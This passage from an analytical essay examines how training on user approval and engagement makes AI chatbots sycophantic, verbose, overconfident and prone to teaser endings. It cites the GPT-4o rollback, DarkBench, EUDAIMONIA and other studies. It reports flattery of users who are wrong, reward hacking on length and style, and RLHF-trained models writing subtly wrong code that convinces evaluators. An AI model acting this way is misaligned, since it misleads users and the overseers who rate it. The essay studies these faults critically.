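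The second account also explains how the model passed review. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company chose to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

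### What OpenAI knows and what it inferred

OpenAI knows directly what it put into the update, how the tests came out and how the model behaved, but it inferred the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part", and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account compares the model with a copy trained without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to test the explanation.

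Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the investigation also gives reason to doubt that the April change was the whole cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. These included the March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI restored after the rollback because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. If the company first added the thumbs reward in April, something else had already made the model flattering in March.

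The idea that several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one is plausible, and the formula for a tuned model's output shows how. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary reward, while the flattering reply scores 1.5 points more on predicted thumbs. The total reward is a weighted average of the two, and s is the weight on thumbs. The flattering reply's advantage is then

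1.5s − (1 − s) = 2.5s − 1,

which becomes positive when s passes 0.4. Suppose the reference model flatters in 10% of its replies and the drift penalty has weight b = 0.1.

| Weight on thumbs (s) | Advantage of the flattering reply | Flattering replies after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.25 | 1% |
| 0.38 (after one change) | −0.05 | 6% |
| 0.46 (after two changes) | +0.15 | 33% |

A team that tested either change alone would see a small increase, and might accept it in return for happier users. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, though it also tests the combined model.

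### Return visits and the decision to release

In early 2023, OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT, at the urging of Nick Turley, who now runs the product. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

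Engineers produced many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise, a member of the team said, but OpenAI released it. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged the problem, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

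The decision to release HH is a clear case of engagement affecting which text people received. It doesn't show that return visits were part of the training reward, since an A/B test only compares finished models. Users had also said they preferred HH, so OpenAI might have chosen it even without looking at return rates.

After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, but they may have been less typical of its users than the A/B testers were. People may also enjoy praise from a chatbot until they see screenshots of it praising everybody else. Because OpenAI withdrew the model so quickly, we don't know whether return visits would eventually have fallen. If they had, a longer A/B test could have caught the problem; otherwise, HH would have kept scoring better on OpenAI's own measure of success.

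Later events suggest that some users never tired of flattery. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating default model, and some users complained that it was cold. That October Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who had access to the message. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can reach such a target with new features or new customers, so the memo isn't evidence that anyone trained a model on return visits. It does show the pressure on staff who have to choose a model when users and testers prefer different ones.

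OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, and some of its remaining users protested. According to OpenAI, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may be several times higher, because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. These people are a tiny minority who stayed with an old model, so their loyalty is weak evidence about the average user. But Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a small group can influence training if it supplies a large share of the positive feedback.

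OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told The Times that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Return visits often are a sign of usefulness, but HH also had higher return rates.

### Whether a thumbs-up is engagement or approval

A thumbs-up is a measured interaction with a product, so it counts as engagement in the broad sense. But the user has read the reply they are judging, which makes a thumbs-up more like a paid rater's judgement than a click on a headline. Which description we use affects what we can conclude about the transfer claim from the GPT-4o update.

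If a thumbs-up counts as engagement, the update supports the claim that optimising for engagement can make generated text worse, and that ordinary precautions can fail to prevent this. OpenAI also rewarded the model for correctness and safety, and checked it with automated tests, expert testers and an A/B test. But this is one failure at one company, which had no test for sycophancy and overruled the people who noticed something wrong. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. We therefore can't tell from the update whether a developer that tested for sycophancy would have caught it.

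If a thumbs-up counts as approval, the GPT-4o update is an example of a wider problem, because models can also learn to flatter from the preferences of paid raters who have no connection to a product's usage figures. A company could therefore refuse advertising and ignore session length but still produce a flattering assistant.

The evidence fits a combination of the two. Approval probably helped make HH flattering during training, and approval and return visits together helped it win the A/B test. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence that a reward of this kind changes text, because the versions differed only in the weight of that reward. The OpenAI case is especially useful because it documents what happened afterwards, when a company had to decide whether to release a model that scored well on these measures.

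### What companies say they optimise

In its August 2025 statement on ChatGPT's goals, OpenAI says it cares whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it changed how it uses feedback after the GPT-4o update and is working on measures of long-term usefulness to supplement "whether you liked the answer in the moment". YouTube similarly replaced clicks with watch time and later added surveys. Its experience suggests that a slower signal can remove some faults, such as misleading thumbnails, but leave faults that satisfy people.

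OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', because people who get real help will keep subscribing. A flat subscription discourages padding, since every unnecessary message uses computing power and brings in no extra money. But the company has less reason to discourage flattery, which may well persuade someone to renew.

Advertising changes the first part of this calculation, because a longer conversation gives the company more chances to show advertisements. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT and promised not to optimise for time spent in the product or let advertisements influence the answers. The promise about time does not cover return visits, which also bring in advertising revenue. The following month Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising, partly because advertising would give it an incentive to maximise how long people spend with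 Claude and how often they return. Anthropic still benefits when people come back, because it sells subscriptions.

Meta has been more open about pursuing engagement, at least for its AI characters, because its engineers published the engagement gains from each version. This is more useful to outsiders than a statement of intent, since they can see which measures Meta used and some of the faults that appeared.

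Outsiders can check what these companies' products do more easily than how the companies make decisions.

| Statement | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks | Whether replies contain padding or teasers | Which figures decide between two candidate models |
| OpenAI pays attention to return visits | Very little, though employees' accounts agree | How much weight return visits get |
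| The Model Spec discourages sycophancy | Whether the model flatters people in tests | Whether other rewards work against the rule |
| ChatGPT suggests breaks in long sessions | Whether the reminders appear | Whether OpenAI would keep them if they reduced use |
| Advertisements don't influence answers | Whether answers differ with and without advertisements | Whether advertising revenue affects which model OpenAI releases |

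### Closing questions and teasers

Kevin Systrom complained about chatbots that "juice engagement" by ending replies with a question. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* gives typical examples, such as "Want me to create a shorter summary?", and attributes them to companies' wish for more training data and better retention figures, but offers no evidence about how any company trained its model. Commenters on Slashdot's report of Systrom's remarks disagreed about how common the practice was. One estimated that only one in 20 of ChatGPT's closing questions was meaningful, while another, who used Perplexity, Claude and Gemini, had noticed no attempt to prolong conversations.

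Some of the endings of ChatGPT's replies in March 2026 were harder to defend as helpful. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces a reply about a haircut called a wolf cut. The reply ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without saying what it was. This withheld information the user would want, much as an Upworthy headline does, although ChatGPT could have given the answer in the same sentence.

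The teasers may have come from an update that OpenAI released on March 3 to ChatGPT's most-used model. Users were sharing them on Reddit by March 7. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says the update "directly reflects user feedback" and reduces dead ends that can interrupt a conversation. A model that learned to avoid dead ends might well learn to end its replies with a teaser. But the "dead ends" may simply have been unnecessary refusals, and a few screenshots can't establish when the teasers began or how many users saw them. OpenAI's release notes for the same month describe an update to cut such phrasing, which suggests that the company saw teasers as a fault, whatever their effect on usage.

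Whether a closing question is useful also depends on what the user asked for. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative designs, includes a scenario about "interaction padding". A programmer has set an assistant to be concise and asks only what is wrong with a loop. The assistant explains the error and how to fix it, then asks, "Would you like help fixing it, or just the explanation?" The programmer has already answered that question. The same offer would be reasonable after a beginner's vague request for help.

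Some questions that prolong a conversation are worth asking. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compares matched pairs of exchanges from several datasets, in which the model asked one user a question expressing curiosity and the other a different kind of question. The curious questions were associated with more engagement, such as follow-up questions from the user, and with more curiosity in the user's next message. The association varied in strength between datasets, and matching can't remove every other difference. Still, a company that rewarded continued conversation might get both more teasers and more questions that make people think.

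Flattery may also prolong conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines how much longer a conversation lasts after different kinds of message, allowing for how far into the conversation each message came. Messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something were among the seven kinds most strongly associated with a longer remaining conversation. This doesn't establish that the flattery prolonged the conversations, because someone already absorbed in a grand theory would both prompt such messages and keep talking. The logs also come from people who reported psychological harm, who are unlikely to be typical.

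### DarkBench and the problem of friendly replies

Researchers can't determine from individual complaints how often assistants use such tactics, so they have built standard tests. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 language models and had three other models judge the replies. The prompts covered six kinds of manipulation, or "dark patterns". One is "user retention", in which a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is.

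| Developer | Replies marked as user retention |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41%, Claude 3 Sonnet 54%, Claude 3 Haiku 77%, Claude 3 Opus 84% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 65%, GPT-4 Turbo 75%, GPT-4o 84%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 95% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro 78%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 83%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 91% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B 65%, Mistral 7B 93% |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B 97% |

The average was 77%, but the prompts were designed to draw out this behaviour. In the published example, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to writes, "i could really use a friend right now". A kind reply could easily count as fostering friendship. The percentages measure how models respond when people ask for companionship. They don't show how often models try to retain people who want help with a task such as a spreadsheet.

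On user retention, the three judges agreed with human annotators in 81% to 88% of cases. This agreement is fairly high, but comparisons between models with similar scores could still be wrong.

Kran and colleagues suggest that the rates reflect each developer's values, because models from the same company tend to behave alike. This is plausible for the average of all six patterns, on which Anthropic's models had the lowest rates. It doesn't hold well for user retention, where the rates for Anthropic's models ranged from 41% to 84%. Two of the three highest rates came from open models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, which anyone can download and run without using the developer's chatbot. Ordinary training to be warm and helpful might explain this as well as a plan to retain users would.

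DarkBench also tests for sycophancy, and found it in only 13% of replies on average and in 16% of GPT-4o's. The test's prompts ask the model to endorse conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as the idea that the Earth is flat. A model could refuse to do this and still praise a user's bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal cafe.

### A larger audit in 2026

*EUDAIMONIA* covers newer models and uses more natural messages. The researchers selected casual messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had language models write variations on others. This produced 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks, each testing whether the reply breaks one of nine rules. The rules prohibit, for example, engagement hooks, flattery and invented personal experiences, and require a model to tell users who seem to be treating it as a person that it is an AI. The table gives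 results for eight of the 26 models.

| Model | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 34% |
| GPT-4o | about 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% |

These totals combine all nine rules, so they don't measure how often each model uses engagement hooks to keep people talking. On hooks alone, Grok 4.7 had the lowest failure rate, and the worst model's was more than 50 percentage points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 36% of the checks for hooks. Flattery was more common, with an average failure rate of 54% across the 26 models.

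The percentages are also higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers kept a check only if ChatGPT's original reply or a new reply from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 had broken the rule. This is a sensible way to find difficult messages, but it makes those older models look worse than a random sample would. Part of the apparent progress since then may come from this selection. The selection can't explain the improvement between Grok 3 and Grok 4.7, because the researchers used neither model to choose the checks.

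Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, four months after the researchers had published the opening messages, so their developers could have trained the models on those messages. To guard against this, the researchers kept a second set of 229 longer conversations private. On this set, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest failure rates, at 20.1% and 24.0% of checks. The rates were higher than on the opening messages partly because a model failed a check if any of its replies in the conversation broke the rule.

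The audit also leaves out much of what people mean by chatbait. The researchers selected casual conversation and filtered out requests for help with problems, so the audit would mostly miss an assistant that ends every recipe or piece of code with three offers of further work. A useful follow-up study could randomly sample practical requests, count the closing offers in the responses and ask the users which offers they wanted.

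Neither audit tested the finished products. Kran and colleagues note that companies keep their system prompts private, and *EUDAIMONIA* sent each message without a system prompt. The products could behave very differently from the models tested, since OpenAI reduced HH's flattery overnight by changing its system prompt. A company could also add an instruction to end on a question, and tests run without the system prompt would not detect it.

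### Why replies can't reveal the training objective

Even a perfect audit of a product's replies couldn't establish what its developer had optimised. In theory, the formula for a tuned model allows someone to work backwards from text to reward. For two possible replies y₁ and y₂,

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = b · [log(p*(y₁)/p_ref(y₁)) − log(p*(y₂)/p_ref(y₂))],

where p* is the tuned model, p_ref the model before tuning and b the weight of the drift penalty. An outsider who talks to a chatbot sees only samples from p*. If flattering replies are common, the reward may have favoured them, or they may have been common before tuning.

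An outsider with access to both models and the value of b could estimate the total reward, but not how much of it came from session length, thumbs-up ratings or paid raters.

A good audit result is just as ambiguous. A model tuned to bring people back tomorrow might give short, accurate answers with no hooks, because those answers bring most people back. Grok's improvement on *EUDAIMONIA* could reflect a filter for certain phrases, a general change of style or a new objective at its developer, xAI, and the audit can't show which.

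Fixed prompts can also miss behaviour that depends on the user. *When Chatbots Accommodate* argues that audits of single outputs don't detect differences between users or changes over time, such as GPT-4.1 asking fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. Williams and colleagues' tuned models behaved badly with susceptible users, but their scores on standard tests barely changed.

OpenAI is in a better position to test its explanation of the GPT-4o update. It could still retrain the April model without the thumbs signal and, separately, with the primary reward restored to its old weight. If removing the thumbs signal ended the flattery, that would support its explanation. If the flattery remained, the more likely causes would be the memory feature, the newer data or whatever had already affected the March version.

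## Length, confidence and flattery as products of approval ratings

A thumbs-up reflects both engagement and approval, so it is unclear from the GPT-4o update which of the two made the model flatter people. Developers also train models on approval alone, using raters' choices between pairs of answers and no product data. If such training is enough to make text longer, more confident and more flattering, inflated text can arise without any engagement metric.

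### How a slight preference for length grows

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tracked length through each step of this process. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, human annotators chose between answers to open-ended questions. Stack ranks answers from the Stack Exchange sites by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both a good answer and a deliberately worse one, so no human had to choose between them.

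| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and predicted reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length doesn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within bands, so almost all of the model's extra reward came from longer answers.

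The annotators' preference for length was slight, but two training steps amplified it. The reward model learned little from most comparisons. It made confident predictions on a small number of easy ones, and in most of those the annotators had preferred the longer answer. Reinforcement learning then magnified the difference in scores. Suppose a long and a short answer are equally likely before training, and raters prefer the long one 55.7% of the time. The usual reward formula scores the long answer 0.23 higher. With a drift penalty of b = 0.1, the tuned model produces the long answer 91% of the time.

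Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, answers from the resulting model beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight ordinary WebGPT drafts gave even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time. Training for length also seems to have made the answers more descriptive, so some of the added text was probably useful.

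Length grew least on Stack, where the signal was upvotes, a form of engagement in the broad sense. Stack's answers were already near the length limit before training, so the smaller increase doesn't show that upvotes are a safer signal.

### What happens when developers correct for length

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common way in which models earn reward without improving. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, which shows that approval can rise without longer answers.

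Some recent reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths questions in *One Bias After Another* (2026). Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An older model did no better than chance at picking the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually picked the padded correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was padded than when it was short.

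All five reward models favoured confident answers. They tended to score a wrong answer higher when it left out the words "I'm not entirely sure", and they picked correct answers less often when those answers expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence effects by removing a single direction from each model's internal representation of the text. The same method didn't work for sycophancy, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

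Correcting one fault can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models, with and without a length penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

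Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't fall, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, to which reward models already give lower scores. This explains the extra confidence better than the extra errors.

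Flattering replies can also be shorter than critical ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because it takes more words to explain why someone is at fault. The length penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy in the researchers' own experiment, but developers who penalise length have reason to check for this effect.

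Few developers publish such checks. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward models or training on preferences, and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

### Public leaderboards

Approval also affects models through public rankings. The research group LMSYS started Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes produce a leaderboard that companies cite when they release a model. The score doesn't include session length or return visits.

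LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt to separate style from content. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and fits the strengths to the votes. Style control adds a term for the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here z contains the differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give each of them. For length, the difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), which LMSYS rescales to make it comparable with the others. The weight for length was 0.249, about eight times that for lists (0.031), and the weights for headings and bold text were smaller still. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, a model whose answer was one unit longer would win 56% of the time against an equally strong model.

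| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

Style therefore mattered a lot for some models, though the leader kept its place. But nobody randomised the length of the answers. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and better. Style control would wrongly attribute some of that improvement to length.

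LMArena later added emojis and emotional tone to its list of style features because newer models seemed more expressive. Chen, Chiang and Li caution in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) that answers with a positive tone may also be better answers. A rival leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

Model judges may favour length even more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an automated judge would have chosen if both had been the same length. This correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters also favour longer answers, so the judge was probably giving length more weight than they did.

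A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how a company can gain by tailoring a model to these voters. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In these contests the model consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

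heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post on X that Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and Meta didn't publish how it had tuned the experimental one. Still, Meta tuned a model for readers' approval and the model wrote inflated text, with no sign that clicks or session lengths played a part.

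A company can also gain by entering many models and promoting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a provider's top score appears to rise with the number of models it releases. Choosing the highest scorer from many models could explain this, but large companies also have the money to build better models. Arena (formerly LMArena) disputes parts of the paper and says it shows the best models to more voters regardless of who made them.

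### Whether raters prefer flattery

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that, all else equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They described pairs of answers from a public dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using 23 features and fitted a model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs.

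But agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also assessed whether the user's claim was valid. It used a language model to score how agreeable each answer was in three datasets. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

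| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Raters therefore have only a weak preference for agreement, and part of it is justified. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement on moral and personal questions even when the user was wrong, possibly because they were often asking about their own lives, while crowdworkers were judging on behalf of an imagined user. The datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

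Some sycophancy appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, or spares the user's feelings when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

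This is good evidence that preference training alone doesn't explain sycophancy, at least in small models, but raters' approval could still be the original source. Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning text was written by larger models that had been through preference training. A small model could have learned to flatter by imitating a model that had learned it from raters.

A model can also become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question and found that 14 models wrongly agreed with users 7 percentage points more often on average. The improved memory in OpenAI's April 2025 update could have had a similar effect.

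### From approval to return visits

The most direct evidence that flattery affects engagement comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in final form in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than people, who endorsed 39% of them. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions.

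The Decoder describes a typical case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans". That figure seems to be the average of three differences, of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, rather than a relative increase. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design, because the researchers selected posts whose authors the community had condemned.

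They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, then read a reply that either defended their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit community that they were wrong. Study 2a also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and study 2b varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In study 3, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

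| Participants' rating | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| They would apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| They would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Trust also rose by 6% to 9% in studies 2a and 3. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. A warm tone had no significant effect on perceived quality or willingness to return. People were responding to the reply's support for their side of the dispute, which a developer couldn't detect from surface signs of warmth such as exclamation marks.

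The result on return visits is based on what participants said they intended to do after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether they came back. The study also had no neutral group. It compared flattery with replies that told people they were wrong, so the difference may come as much from a dislike of criticism as from the appeal of praise. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group is hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval. A reply that set out both sides and then asked a question might be close to neutral.

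Even so, approval and willingness to return rose together in all three experiments. A developer who trains only on ratings may therefore increase return visits without measuring them. Selecting for return visits may also increase flattery, even if no raters are involved. Users preferred OpenAI's candidate HH and returned to it more often, which fits this pattern.

### Answers that convince without being correct

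Flattery appeals to people's wish to be right, but raters can also approve of an error because they don't notice it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate a model's answers from before and after ordinary training on human feedback, and checked their judgements for accuracy. After training, the model was better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, although the researchers hadn't designed the reward to encourage this.

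The programming task shows how this can happen. Training removed the errors that evaluators could catch and left others in place. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

Confidence can mislead raters in a similar way. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the length penalty made the model's stated confidence a worse guide to whether its answer was right. The score for this fell from 0.72 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. *Machine Bullshit* found a similarly weakened link between what a tuned model had learned and what it told users.

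Asking raters to pay more attention to accuracy may not be enough. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When the researchers collected separate scores for accuracy and other qualities, model judges became considerably better at assessing facts, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly. Raters who don't know the answer also need a way to check it.

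### Feedback after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how the advice turned out. Waiting is slow and expensive, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates the outcome. The model gives advice, a simulation predicts what happens if the user follows it, and the evaluator sees the prediction before rating the advice. A shopping assistant that invents a product feature might please a customer at first, but it would get a poor rating once the simulated customer had tried to use the feature.

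The researchers tested this on three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people. Training on hindsight made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. This supports the formal models' prediction that a fault spreads less if people notice it before they give feedback. It also suggests that approval can be an acceptable target if people know what they are approving.

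Rating advice in hindsight helps only when the outcome reveals what was wrong with it. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of complicated decisions. Personal advice seems especially difficult to judge this way. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people surer they were right and less willing to make amends. Someone who loses a friend as a result may blame the friend and still rate the chatbot highly months later. A simulation would have to include the friend's point of view, which the flattering replies tended to leave out.

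### Separating approval from engagement

The table tentatively divides the faults. The last column lists signals that could plausibly strengthen each fault or produce it without approval ratings.

| Fault | Is approval enough? | Engagement signals that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary length and formatting | Yes | Session length |
| Confident errors | Yes | Clicks, if readers can't check the claim first |
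| Flattery | Yes, though training on examples can also produce it | Return visits, further messages |
| Teasers and withheld facts | Probably not | Clicks, further messages |
| Pleas not to leave | Probably not | Further messages |

Approval ratings probably don't produce teasers, because a rater who compares two answers can see that one of them withholds something. Clicks and further messages can reward teasers, because a reader clicks before seeing what is missing and may send another message to ask for it. Meta's experiment with heart reactions offers some support, since it made closing questions rarer. Polite offers of help are harder to classify, because raters may like them as a courtesy.

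To test this division, a company could start with one model that has had only supervised fine-tuning and measure its faults. It would collect several signals on the same replies: a paid rater's preference, the user's own rating, whether the user sent another message, and whether the user returned within a week. It would train a separate copy of the model on each signal, plus one on randomly shuffled labels to show the effect of tuning itself. The copies would need to be trained on the same amount of data and end up a similar distance from the starting model, because heavier tuning could make a copy look worse whatever its signal.

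These copies alone wouldn't fully separate the causes, because a flattering reply can earn both a high rating and another message. The company would also need to train on pairs of replies that differ in only one of these signals. One copy could learn from pairs that raters considered equally good but that differed in how often users continued, and another from pairs that users continued equally often but that raters judged differently. If the copy trained on continuation alone developed teasers and the copy trained on approval alone did not, the teasers would come from training on engagement. If both became equally flattering, removing engagement data from training would not be enough to stop the flattery.

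Return visits would be the hardest signal to use, since a person may read dozens of replies before deciding whether to come back. A company could randomly assign each user to one style of reply for several weeks and compare how many return. It would also need to ask those users later whether the advice was good, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them as readily as to one that helps them.
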